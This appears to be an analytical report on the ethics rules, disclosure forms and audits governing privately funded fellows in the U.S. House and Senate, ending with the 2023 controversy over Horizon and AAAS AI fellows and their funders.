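According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, outside groups may send a Senate office research, memos and draft legislation, as long as the office does not direct or control their work. A think tank's AI expert can therefore write a bill on her own and email it to a senator's aide. If she becomes a fellow, the aide directs her work, so the fellowship needs a separate exception.

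As in the House, the exception covers programs that exist primarily to educate the participant. The supervising senator decides whether a program qualifies, even though the senator's office stands to gain from the fellow's work. The Senate Ethics Committee (2021) defines a fellow more broadly than the House does. A fellow may be a private-sector employee or someone on a fellowship sponsored by an outside body, such as a foundation. TechCongress and Horizon fellows fit this definition easily.

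Senate Rule 41 creates the largest difference between the chambers. The U.S. Senate's *Standing Rules of the Senate* bar an office from using someone's full-time services for more than 90 days in a calendar year unless the person already works for the government or agrees in writing to follow the Senate Code of Official Conduct as an employee would. The code then treats the sponsor's pay to the fellow as if it came from the Senate. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Senate Ethics Manual* (2003), the general conflict of interest provisions apply to fellows from their first day, whether or not they are paid.

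Senate fellows come under rules that the Senate wrote for its own staff, and some of these could especially affect technologists. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Conflicts of Interest* requires committee staff who earn more than $25,000 and serve over 90 days to sell substantial holdings that the committee's actions may directly affect, unless the ethics committee gives written permission to keep them. A former Google engineer who joined the Senate Commerce Committee with a large block of Google shares would presumably have to sell them. Staff who earn more than $25,000 also may not affiliate with a firm to provide professional services, such as engineering or consulting, for pay. A specialist on leave from a consultancy could therefore have trouble in the Senate, even though they would fit the House definition of a fellow well.

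The code also limits lobbying after the fellowship. Someone who has worked full-time for more than 90 days may not return to the same senator's office as a lobbyist for a year, even if they were an unpaid intern. In 2026, the one-year ban covers the whole Senate for people who earn $130,500 or more. The 2027 salary for Horizon's ordinary fellows is $500 below that threshold, though their payment in place of benefits might push them over it. Horizon's senior fellows will be well above it, and their pay also exceeds $151,661, the 2026 level at which the Senate caps outside earnings and requires a financial disclosure report.

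Senators may not solicit money for the programs that supply their fellows. If a program was set up by or for a particular senator, the Senate Ethics Committee also bars that senator from receiving reports on its contributors. A senator who does not know the donors cannot reward them, but this also makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid, because an office needs to know who funds its fellow to tell which subjects the fellow should not work on.

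### Which funders restrict a fellow's work

The Senate Ethics Committee gives two different rules about funders on the same web page. Under the main text, fellows whose pay or expenses come primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry" may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. In the questions and answers further down, the committee omits the word "primarily" and bars participants from working on issues related to the interests of an outside entity that funds the program.

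The difference could matter a great deal to TechCongress, which says it has no dominant funder. If only a main funder counts, its fellows can probably work on anything, but if every funder counts, an office would have to consider the interests of the Knight Foundation, the Packard Foundation and all its other funders. The two rules lead to the same result for a program that depends on one large donor.

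The main-funder wording appears in the Senate Ethics Committee's 2003 manual and in *Prohibition on Unofficial Office Accounts*, a 2013 version of the web guidance. But the same part of the manual gives the example of a professor whose funding comes "in whole or in part" from a foundation. The foundation's interests determine which subjects she must avoid, and may keep her off some committees altogether.

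When an umbrella organization administers a fellowship, the Senate ethics committee looks at every source of money that pays the fellow or covers the fellowship's expenses. If the umbrella organization pays nothing, its interests do not determine what the fellow may do. The committee still considers the interests of a company that pays for a fellow through a scientific society. The House guidance instead focuses on the sponsor and the fellow's affiliations.

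In more recent guidance, the Senate Ethics Committee uses the stricter version, telling fellows that they may not work on issues related to the interests of an outside entity if they accept pay or expenses from it. The committee cites the 2003 manual for this but omits the manual's condition that the money come primarily from one source.

The two rules can be partly reconciled. A main funder's interests might always be off limits, while the treatment of smaller funders might depend on the particular fellow and bill. The 2003 manual supports this reading, since it calls for a case-by-case analysis and advises offices to consult the committee before a fellow starts. The shorter web answer doesn't provide for such a judgment, so a cautious office would treat every funder as relevant. The committee keeps its advice to offices confidential, so outsiders can't easily learn which rule it applies.

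### Money or policy aims

If a funder's "interest" means only a financial interest, most foundations would have little or no interest in an AI bill, and the fellows they support could work on almost anything. If it also includes policy aims, fellows supported by a foundation that wants stricter AI safety rules could not work on the bills the foundation cares about most.

The Senate's guidance suggests that a conflict of interest need not involve money. The Senate Ethics Committee includes foundations among the funders whose interests can restrict a fellow, and observes that most entities have "identifiable legislative interests". A charity can have a strong interest in legislation without standing to profit from it. The committee also objects when a Senate employee sits on the board of an outside organization that deals with the same topics as the employee's official duties. It calls this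 a "subject matter conflict", which can exist even if nobody makes money.

Read literally, though, the wider meaning would bar many specialists from working on the subjects they know best. Professional societies run most of the science and technology fellowships on the Senate's list. The American Chemical Society surely has legislative interests in chemistry, and it would make little sense for the Senate to advertise the society's fellowship and then bar the fellow from working on chemistry. The committee presumably intends a narrower meaning.

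In the Senate ethics committee's example, a naval officer on a Senate fellowship may work on matters of general interest to the Navy, but not on issues that could particularly benefit her or her government position. This suggests that a fellow funded by a foundation might be allowed to work on AI in general, but not on a bill that the foundation was campaigning for. The analogy is imperfect because the committee regards government fellows as already serving the public. It also leaves the first decision about them to the supervising senator and normally intervenes only when there is an actual conflict.

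The restriction is best read as covering a funder's policy aims as well as its financial interests, at least when the funder has taken a position on a particular bill. An office that checked only whether a funder could profit from a bill would be taking a risk. How far the restriction extends beyond specific bills is unsettled, and this question is central to the later dispute over the 2023 AI fellows.

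### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The text of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 does not support the claim in news reports that it allows nonprofits like Horizon to pay fellows on Capitol Hill. Politico made this claim in 2023, and The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* reprinted the passage. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* made the same claim.

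The Act allows the head of a "Federal agency" to bring in someone from a state or local government, a university or certain kinds of nonprofit. An assignment can last two years and be extended by up to two more. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* defines a federal agency to include executive agencies, military departments and the courts. The definition also includes several bodies that serve Congress, among them the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office, the Architect of the Capitol and the long-closed OTA. It does not mention the House, the Senate, their committees or members' offices. Since Congress listed so many of its support bodies, it probably left out its own offices on purpose.

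The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal civil service, can add "similar agencies" in the legislative branch to the list in the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). A senator's personal office does not much resemble the Library of Congress, which is already on the list. *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), in the Code of Federal Regulations text current to June 2026, lists the same agencies as the statute. House and Senate offices are not covered unless OPM has separately decided to include them.

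The regulations also suit permanent staff on loan better than newly recruited fellows. A participant from a nonprofit must have held a career position there for at least 90 days. The nonprofit must provide services such as research, advice or education to governments or to universities concerned with public management, and the federal agency must certify that it is eligible. A fellow whom Horizon starts paying on her first day in a Senate office would not meet the 90-day requirement.

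The news reports are more reliable about the executive branch. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who advised the Biden White House on AI, told the Washington Examiner that he was one of the AI experts whom Presidents Biden and Trump had brought in under the Act (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*). Sponsors that place people in both branches can therefore use the Act for some fellows but not for those in Congress, which may explain the confusion.

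Congress has separate legislation for borrowing staff, but the law that the Committee on House Administration cites for detailees does not extend to nonprofits. Another statute generally forbids federal officials to accept voluntary services. In February 1977 the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, decided that this statute applies to members of Congress but lets them use volunteers who agree in advance to work without pay. The statute is meant to prevent later claims for money that Congress has not appropriated. The same reasoning should cover a fellow whose salary comes entirely from a sponsor, although the House Ethics Committee discusses the decision only in connection with volunteers.

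Fellowships in Congress therefore depend mainly on the chambers' own rules and the exceptions their ethics committees have made. Either chamber could restrict fellowships without passing a law. The table compares the current rules.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| General ban on private support | Rule 24; Advisory Opinion No. 6 extends it to donated services | Rule 38, for cash and in-kind support |
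| Definition of a fellow | Someone in a mid-career program whose employer keeps paying them | A private-sector employee or the holder of an outside fellowship |
| Purpose of the program | Primarily to educate the participant, with no undue advantage to special interests | Primarily to educate the participant, as the supervising senator judges |
| Fundraising | Members and staff may not raise money for programs that place fellows in their own offices | Senators may not solicit for the programs |
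| Work a fellow must avoid | Anything that directly or indirectly benefits the sponsor or others with whom the fellow is affiliated | Issues related to the interests of a main funder or, in the stricter version, any outside funder |
| Funders behind the sponsor | No specific rule, only the general condition about special interests | The committee considers every source of funds |
| Code of conduct | The committee recommends that offices require compliance, but cannot enforce the rules against people who are not employees | Fellows must agree in writing to follow it if they work full-time for more than 90 days in a calendar year |
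| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Does not name House offices | Does not name Senate offices |

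## What the public can learn about who pays a fellow

An outsider needs to know who pays a fellow to judge whether the fellow's work conflicts with the payer's interests. In the Senate, the supervising senator must report who pays on a public form. In the House, nobody has to report it, and the sponsor's website is often the only place to look.

### The Senate's paperwork

The first document due is Form 41.6, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services*. A senator must file one for anyone who works in the office at least eight hours a week for more than four weeks in a calendar year, if someone other than the US government pays for that work. For committee fellows, the committee's chair files the report, or its senior minority member if the fellow works for the minority. The first report is due within a week of the fellow passing the four-week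 mark. Further reports are due on the last day of every quarter and within a week of the fellow's departure.

Form 41.4 is the Senate Ethics Committee's *Agreement to Comply with the Senate Code of Official Conduct*, which the fellow signs. The senator files it immediately after the fellow completes 90 days of full-time work in a calendar year. The count starts again in January, so a fellow who arrives in mid-October may not have to sign until about the end of March. The committee's *Ethics Certification Officers*, a 2021 guide for office administrators, is stricter and requires the form for every fellow the office expects to pass 90 days.

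Under the form's instructions, which quote the Congressional Record for March 1977, "full-time" includes someone who works half an hour a day less than the regular staff, or who has a second job at night. The supervisor also enters the amount of outside pay on Form 41.4, but the form has no space for its source.

Only the best-paid fellows must file personal financial disclosures. The threshold is 120% of the lowest salary at GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale. That was $150,160 in 2025 and is $151,661 in 2026, according to the House Ethics Committee's *The 2026 Outside Earned Income Limit and Salaries Triggering the Financial Disclosure* (2026). Senate fellows paid at that rate for more than 60 days, counting both outside pay and any Senate salary, must report their assets and sources of income. They must file the first report within 30 days of starting, then others each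 May and when they leave. Under the 2021 guide, fellows do not have to file the separate stock-trade reports required of highly paid Senate staff.

Few technology fellows earn enough to reach the threshold. TechCongress's mid-career fellows are far below it. An ordinary Horizon fellow will receive $147,000 in 2027, including the payment in place of benefits, and that would still be below the 2026 threshold. Only Horizon's new senior fellows are clearly above it. For most Senate fellows, Form 41.6 is therefore the only official public record of who pays them.

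### One fellow's form

Suppose that an ordinary Horizon fellow joined the majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee on 6 July 2026 for 12 months. The chair's first report would look like this:

| Item on Form 41.6 | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Name of supervisor | The senator who chairs the committee |
| 2. Name of individual | The fellow |
| 3. Office in which service is provided | Senate Commerce Committee |
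| 4. Approximate hours per week | 40 |
| 5. Amount or rate of outside compensation | $113,000 a year |
| 6. Sources of the compensation | Horizon Institute for Public Service, with its address |
| 7. Date service began | 6 July 2026 |
| 8. Date service ended | Blank until the final report |

The chair would have to file this by about 10 August. Quarterly reports would follow on 30 September, 31 December, 31 March and 30 June, and a final report in July 2027, for six filings in all. The fellow's signed agreement would be due in early October.

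Every entry in the table is correct, but the table doesn't show where Horizon got the $113,000. The heading of item 6, "Sources of such compensation", could cover a foundation that supplied the money. But the instruction beneath it is to give the name and address of the "sponsoring service or organization", so Open Philanthropy does not have to be listed. This gap became an issue in 2023, when critics complained that Horizon's funding was hidden.

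The gap also makes the Senate's conflict rules harder to apply. The ethics committee considers every source of money behind a fellowship when it decides which subjects a fellow must avoid, but its form collects only the sponsor's name. To follow the rule, an office has to ask the sponsor about its funders, and outsiders can check only if the sponsor publishes them.

*Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, an audit by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives a real example. The Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies sent four fellows to Congress in 2017 and 2018, and their reports correctly named the institute as their source of pay. The institute's website listed Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute among the sponsors of its fellowship program. POGO did not know whether these sponsors had any contact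 with the fellows, and nothing in the reports would have prompted anyone to ask.

Some fellows paid by other scientific societies have wrongly listed AAAS, which helped to place them, as the source of their money. An IEEE-USA fellow in Senator Jon Tester's office did this in 2010–11.

### Where to read the forms

According to the U.S. Senate, its Office of Public Records has handled filings under the code of conduct since 1978. Forms 41.4 and 41.6 were not available electronically when POGO researched its 2016 study, *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, so the group had to consult them at the office during business hours. The forms were still not online at the time of POGO's later audit, which covered filings up to July 2018.

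The office's U.S. Senate web page links to databases of lobbying reports but offers nothing similar for fellows. Anyone who wants to see a fellow's forms apparently still has to go to Room 144 of the Hart Senate Office Building or contact the office.

### No equivalent in the House

In 2016, POGO found that the House did not require any report on fellows' pay and had no records to review. Current House guidance does not require such a report either. The House Ethics Committee expects a sponsor to be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing, but its manual has no instruction for the office to file the letter anywhere. The committee's *Highlights of the House Ethics Rules* (2025) instructs offices to check for conflicts based on who pays the fellow, but that check is also internal.

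House committees publish a good deal about their other staff. The Committee on House Administration's handbook, updated in June 2026, requires each committee to submit a monthly report that the public can read online. The report lists the committee's employees, with their job titles and salaries, and its detailees, with the dates of their loans. The requirement does not mention fellows, even though the handbook counts them as committee staff. The public can therefore learn more easily about a taxpayer-funded engineer on loan from the Department of Energy than about one paid by a private organization.

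Financial disclosures do not supply the missing information. The House uses the same threshold, but its requirement applies to officers and employees, and the House Ethics Committee does not regard fellows as employees unless the House pays them. A senior Horizon fellow would have to disclose her finances if she worked for a senator, but apparently not if she worked for a representative.

Some sponsors publish the information themselves, though a sponsor with something to hide is unlikely to do so. TechCongress lists its fellows' host offices and its pay rates. POGO, which had two fellows with House committees at the time of its second audit, posts a report on each of its fellows. The reports are modeled on the Senate's and give the stipend, the fellowship's length and the supervising office.

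### The stricter rules on travel

Both chambers are much stricter about privately paid travel. An aide must apply to the ethics committee at least 30 days before a trip and get written approval. In the House, the application includes the agenda, a form from the trip's sponsor and the signature of the aide's employing member, and the aide files a public disclosure with the Clerk of the House afterwards. Senate staff have 30 days after a trip to file their disclosure, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *U.S. Senate Code of Official Conduct Training* (2026). By 2015, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Public Financial Disclosure (Senate Rule 34)* web page had a section for data on gifts and outside-paid travel.

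In May 2026, the ITI Institute, a nonprofit whose parent is a technology trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, meals and meetings with executives of companies such as Nvidia and Google. The aides included senior counsels on the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force, according to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026). House aides must get approval for such a trip and disclose it. If the institute had instead paid an engineer to work in one of the same House offices for a year, nobody would have had to file a report, though the office would have had to keep her away from work that benefited the institute.

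### POGO's audits

For the 2016 study, POGO examined all 2,014 forms on file at the Office of Public Records on 22 April of that year, some dating back to 1988. About 27% omitted the source of the fellow's pay, and about 24% omitted the amount. Most of the fellowships lasted a year and paid far less than a permanent job. Exceptions included an engineer who spent almost four years in Senator Harry Reid's office while IEEE-USA paid him $120,000 a year.

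The 27% figure makes compliance look worse than it was, because the 2,014 forms included both types of form and Form 41.4 has no space for the source. In its later audit, POGO gave figures for the supervisors' reports alone. From 1988 to 2016, about 16% of these reports lacked the source and 17% lacked the amount. Of the 442 reports that the office received between April 2016 and July 2018, about 14% lacked the source and about 14% lacked the amount.

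Even these lower figures may overstate the problem. When a fellow leaves, the supervisor has to fill in only the two names and the end date on the final report. One of the six reports in the Horizon example (17%) would therefore properly have no source or amount. POGO does not mention excluding final reports, so many of the blanks it counted may have been proper.

The missing forms are better evidence that offices ignored the rule. POGO compared the files with IEEE-USA's public list of 87 congressional fellows since 1974, slightly under half of whom had worked in the Senate. It found no forms for 76% of the Senate fellows. Some of these fellows served before the Senate began collecting the forms, and the files POGO saw went back only to 1988, so compliance in later years was probably better than the 76% figure suggests.

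The later audit avoided most of this difficulty by using recent fellows from two larger programs, AAAS and the American Political Science Association (APSA).

| Program | Period | Senate placements | Filed at least one form | Filed both forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS | 2008–18 | 230 | 42% | 30% |
| AAAS | 2017–18 only | 26 | Not given | 50% |
| APSA | 2010–18 | 89 | 37% | 26% |

Over the full period, more than half of the fellows in each program had no forms in the Senate's files. The AAAS directory is incomplete, but that would not explain why so many of the fellows it lists have no forms. The last year shows some improvement, but it includes only 26 fellows and is weak evidence of a trend.

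Much of this looks like ignorance of the rule. Senator Ron Wyden's office filed 82 forms between 1997 and 2000 and none from 2001 to 2011, although it had at least one IEEE-USA fellow during the gap. Other offices filed forms they did not need. Senator Michael Bennet's office filed them for its own chief of staff and listed Bennet as the source of his pay. Senate ethics staff told POGO that offices would know about the requirement from training on the ethics manual, but POGO found no direct mention of it in the training documents. The Senate Ethics Committee's June 2026 training slides still mention neither form, though they cover the financial disclosures that highly paid fellows must file.

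### Two cases from 2016

Stephanie Teich-McGoldrick was a fellow with the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources in 2015–16. Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory that a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran for the Department of Energy, paid her $124,000. The committee has jurisdiction over the department's laboratories. In April 2016 Senator Maria Cantwell thanked her by name for her work on a large energy bill, which included measures to modernize the power grid and make it more secure, a field in which Sandia says it plays a key role.

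POGO called this an apparent conflict of interest, but conceded that she might have avoided every part of the bill that affected Sandia. A Sandia spokesman told the group that Sandia's fellows "never work on specific programs or issues that affect the labs" and that it sends them only when Congress asks. The public record does not show whether she worked on those parts of the bill. The forms gave her employer and pay, but they have no space for the bills a fellow works on, and POGO could connect her to this one only because a senator thanked her.

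In the second case there were no forms. Robert Bartolo, an IEEE-USA fellow, worked for Senator Bob Casey in 2014–15. Casey had introduced a bill to create places along interstate highways where drivers could charge electric cars or buy other clean fuels. Bartolo tried to get parts of it into a highway bill and looked for ways to fit it into the energy committee's work. IEEE-USA's 2014 policy recommendations called for charging stations along interstates and wider use of biofuels.

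Casey's communications director replied that most of the office's fellows came from government agencies and that the office barred any others from working on issues that could conflict with their organizations' interests. This is hard to reconcile with the account of his year that Bartolo wrote for IEEE-USA. It is less clear whether he broke a rule. IEEE-USA had a policy position on charging stations, but POGO did not show that IEEE-USA stood to profit from them, and it is unsettled whether a sponsor's policy aims count as an interest. The office's failure to file is much easier to judge, because it had filed forms for three other fellows in 2008 and 2009.

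The later audit describes a case with a closer link between the sponsor and the bill. The American Nuclear Society paid Benjamin Reinke $60,000 while he worked for the Senate energy committee on the same 2016 energy bill. The society had lobbied on a nuclear bill that the Senate added to the energy bill as an amendment. Reinke wrote on the society's blog that he had worked on the energy bill and "a number of associated amendments", but did not identify them. The society told POGO that it had an "arms-length relationship" with its fellows and followed all the relevant ethics rules.

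### Proposals for reform

POGO considered fellowships valuable to Congress and did not want to abolish them. In 2016 it recommended that the House require its members to report the source and amount of any pay that people in their offices receive from outside the government. It wanted the Senate Ethics Committee to contact offices that reported no fellows and to train all offices at the start of each Congress. It also asked both chambers to move the forms to a public electronic system. The later audit repeated these ideas and urged sponsors to voluntarily disclose more about their fellows.

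POGO did not estimate what this would cost. The reporting should be cheap, since Form 41.6 has eight short items and a senator files it about six times for a year-long fellow. House committees could add fellows to the monthly reports they already publish. An online system would cost more to set up, but the Senate already runs one for financial disclosures. The larger expense might be the time ethics committee staff would spend chasing offices that do not file.

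POGO's proposal to extend the Senate's form to the House would not reveal who funds a sponsor, because it covers only the direct source of a fellow's pay. Requiring sponsors to name their funders would be more burdensome. A sponsor that pools general grants from several foundations could not easily say which of them paid for a particular fellow, and some donors might stop giving if they had to be named. Attaching a list of the sponsor's largest funders to the form would avoid the need to match funders to fellows and still give an office most of what it needs to check for conflicts.

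Congress does not appear to have adopted any of POGO's main proposals. Others who want to modernize the House have had different priorities for fellows. The nonprofit POPVOX Foundation's *119th House Rules Recommendations*, written for the Congress that began in January 2025, proposes giving fellows official laptops and phones and requiring a security review for those with remote access to the House network. It does not propose that anyone disclose who pays fellows. The House adopts its rules at the start of each Congress, so its next chance to add a reporting requirement comes in January 2027.

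## The 2023 dispute over AI fellows and their funders

Most of the objections to AI fellows in Congress go back to two articles that Brendan Bordelon wrote for Politico. The first, *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington*, appeared on 13 October 2023 and was about fellows whom Open Philanthropy was funding through Horizon. The second, published on 3 December, was about AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in the Senate with help from Microsoft, Google and other companies. Congress was then deciding whether to regulate AI at all, so a few well-placed aides could have considerable influence.

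### Horizon and Open Philanthropy

Horizon began as a project inside Open Philanthropy. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, had worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI before helping launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that also got most of its money from Open Philanthropy. He wanted to train technical people for policy jobs but had no nonprofit of his own, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the program. It provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview with Zwetsloot.

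Only two of the 15 fellows in that class went to Congress, according to a list published by Open Philanthropy. The class had ten fellows in AI and five in biosecurity. Ten of the 15 joined think tanks and three joined executive agencies. Max Katz, who came from the chipmaker Nvidia, worked on technology and energy for Senator Martin Heinrich, and Julia Pan joined the Senate Commerce Subcommittee on Space and Science.

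By October 2023 the program had fellows in several offices leading on AI. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was working on AI legislation with three colleagues: Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Politico reported that each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled a plan to license AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

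Politico's count of "more than a dozen" AI fellows included people at agencies and think tanks, so the number in Congress was smaller. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) presented the findings to Fortune readers as a case of Silicon Valley covertly steering policy from the inside. She also noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, more than 20 times what Open Philanthropy spent on its first class of fellows. The two sums are not directly comparable because fellows, unlike lobbyists, already work in the office and don't have to ask for a meeting.

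Horizon became an independent nonprofit after the first class but kept its original donors. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, the Washington Examiner reported. That was more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first independent year. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the launch grants would cover Horizon's costs for a while and that it now had to raise money from a wide range of sources.

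### The AAAS cohort

AAAS recruited its AI fellows quickly, emailing a call for "Rapid Response AI Fellows in Congress" on 21 July 2023 with a deadline of 5 August. In *Urgent*, Ahearn (2023) forwarded a copy of the call to a list of anthropologists. By the time of Politico's December report, six fellows were working in the Senate, including in the offices of Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows.

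Craig Mundie, a former senior Microsoft executive, helped start the program. About 35% of the money came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, all of which had a direct commercial interest in AI rules. Horizon contributed another $150,000, which financially connected the two programs that Politico examined. Some of the money behind the AAAS fellows may therefore have come originally from Horizon's donors.

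Technology companies also supported other fellows. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, a nonprofit that runs fellowships on Capitol Hill, had fellows "presented by" Google and Facebook. Such sponsorship is easier to see than a company's share of a pooled fund because the company's name is attached to the fellowship.

### The charge of a conflict of interest

Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on congressional oversight, told Politico that the AI industry was inserting its own staffers into Congress, where they might write the laws on AI. "That is a conflict of interest," he said. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of technology companies, also objected to fellows backed by industry money.

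The charge could be true even if every fellow is honest. An office takes an AI fellow because nobody else there understands the subject well, so nobody else may notice if the fellow's memos leave out an option or treat a disputed claim as settled. The fellow will also need another job within a year or so, and many of the obvious employers are think tanks and nonprofits that depend on the same donors. Even a conscientious fellow might hesitate to recommend something those donors would strongly dislike.

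Open Philanthropy also had unusually close ties to AI companies. It had committed a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, had sat on OpenAI's board and was married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. Moskovitz had personally invested in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner.

Stretton nevertheless went too far in calling the fellows the industry's staffers. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that doesn't sell AI, and most of its money came from a fortune made at Facebook. His description fits the AAAS cohort better, although AAAS employed those fellows and most of the money came from sources other than the companies.

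POGO had earlier criticized fellowships where the financial interest was much more direct. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, paid a fellow $90,868 in a year when she worked for Senator Maria Cantwell on a major energy bill. Battelle, the contractor that runs the laboratory, lobbied on every title of the bill, which would have authorized $50 million for a program to help industry and universities use the national laboratories. It is harder to name a provision of an AI bill that would have brought Open Philanthropy money.

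Horizon mainly replied that donors have no say over its fellows. Zwetsloot said its relationship with Open Philanthropy had been "hands-off" from the beginning. He also told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down donors who appear to want to influence specific policy outcomes through the fellowship. Horizon takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for their beliefs and lets the host office direct fellows' work. Defenders of the fellowships added that senior aides supervise fellows closely and that philanthropic donors, unlike companies, have no profits to protect.

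These replies are fairly good evidence that nobody was giving fellows orders. They are less convincing about selection, since a funder that can help decide who becomes a fellow doesn't need to direct them afterwards. In a 2022 document, the program's organizers said they would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interests. They also said they supported ideological diversity. The two statements are compatible, because conservatives and progressives can both worry about the long-term effects of AI. But a cohort split evenly between the parties can still agree on how much attention Congress should pay to catastrophic risks, the question critics cared about most.

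The claim that the program never considered applicants' beliefs therefore needs qualification. But a preference for people with certain interests is weaker than a test of opinion, and Horizon may well have dropped that preference after becoming independent. Horizon again denied screening for ideological alignment when the Washington Examiner asked in 2025. By then it had placed nine fellows with Republican offices and six with Democratic ones. Some fellows had published essays against heavy AI regulation and against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. These facts make a strict ideological test unlikely, though they do not rule out a mild preference.

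The argument about profit has a similar weakness. It is true of Open Philanthropy as an organization, but in 2023 Moskovitz still personally owned a stake in Anthropic, whose business Congress was considering regulating. By 2025 the stake was reportedly worth about $500 million. He moved it to his charity that year to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, so he evidently thought outsiders could reasonably see one.

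Supervision by senior aides is also only a partial safeguard. POGO points out that senators have a duty to monitor their fellows' activities for potential conflicts. A legislative director can easily see that a fellow is working on a bill that affects a sponsor, but will find it much harder to notice that the fellow has set a technical threshold a little too high.

Critics also worried about fellows who had worked for AI companies. Zwetsloot answered that former employees do not necessarily support their old companies and that some are quite critical because of what they saw there. Travis Moore of TechCongress argued more broadly in Politico's December report that offices with technical staff are better able to resist lobbyists. This is plausible, since an aide who understands how a model is trained can tell when a company exaggerates the cost of a safety test. But Moore runs a fellowship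 program, and his claim would be more persuasive with evidence comparing how offices with and without such staff respond to lobbying.

The fellows POGO places in Congress agree in writing not to work on issues that would benefit it, and POGO talks to them only about matters such as pay and administration. Finalists disclose their affiliations, and some have to sell assets or stay out of certain work. If Horizon fellows signed an agreement listing the main funders and the bills to avoid, that would answer Stretton more directly than a general assurance that donors stay out of the program.

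### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Some critics made a separate charge that the fellows would lead Congress to worry about the wrong problems. These critics included Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University. Some AI systems were already discriminating against people in hiring or wrongly matching their faces to those of suspects. The critics feared that a network concerned with catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps make biological weapons or escapes human control, would draw attention away from such harms.

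Congress has limited time for technology legislation, and staff strongly influence how members use it by choosing which experts to invite and which proposals to put in memos. If several of the leading offices get their AI advice from people with the same concerns, those concerns can come to seem like expert consensus. A member who asks for a second opinion may get it from a think tank with the same funder as those advisers.

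Venkatasubramanian also questioned the basis for the more extreme predictions. He told Politico that proposed rules limiting who may work on "risky" AI would leave today's leading developers in the best position. A large company can afford lawyers and safety evaluations that a start-up cannot.

Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that rules for the most capable models would instead impose costs on companies that already have vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and leave start-ups with less dangerous systems alone. Whether he is right depends on how Congress writes the rule. A license required only above a very high threshold of computing power would exempt nearly every start-up at first. If the threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, more small companies will cross it each year, strengthening Venkatasubramanian's objection.

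The biographies of the first class offer some evidence on the charge. Three of the 15 fellows had worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Center on Long-Term Risk, all of which studied long-term or catastrophic dangers. All three went to think tanks. At least three other fellows had worked on bias, algorithmic fairness or AI ethics, including Julia Pan, one of the two fellows placed in Congress. One fellow spent the placement on a project about equity in civic technology at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

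What the class's members had studied was therefore more varied than the charge suggests. However, people's research histories are an imperfect guide to their views, and this was one small class from the year before the dispute. Zwetsloot made a similar point about later fellows, some of whom worked on auditing AI tools for equity or on technology infrastructure in Africa. He also stressed that fellows and their hosts decide on the work together, without Horizon.

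The dispute was mostly about people's affiliations, which do not show whether fellows shifted Congress's attention. A senator who already worries about AI disasters is more likely to want a fellow who knows about them, so a match between a fellow's interests and an office's bills does not show who influenced whom. Establishing influence would require comparing similar offices with and without fellows, or finding memos in which a fellow talked a member out of working on discrimination.

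### The charge of hidden funding

Critics also complained that the public could not easily see who was paying. This complaint is weakest for Open Philanthropy's support of the first class. More than a year before Politico's report, Open Philanthropy had named all 15 fellows on its website, with their biographies and host offices. Anyone who knew to look there could learn that it was supporting an aide to Heinrich, but a lobbyist or constituent meeting that aide would have had little reason to look.

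Once Horizon became the sponsor, the Senate's disclosure form had to name only Horizon. Tax filings now give partial information about its donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an online profile that compiles the filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024.

| Funder | Recorded grants, 2022–24 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $11.8 million | 39% |
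| National Philanthropic Trust | $7.5 million | 25% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5 million | 22% |
| Eight other funders | $4.3 million | 14% |

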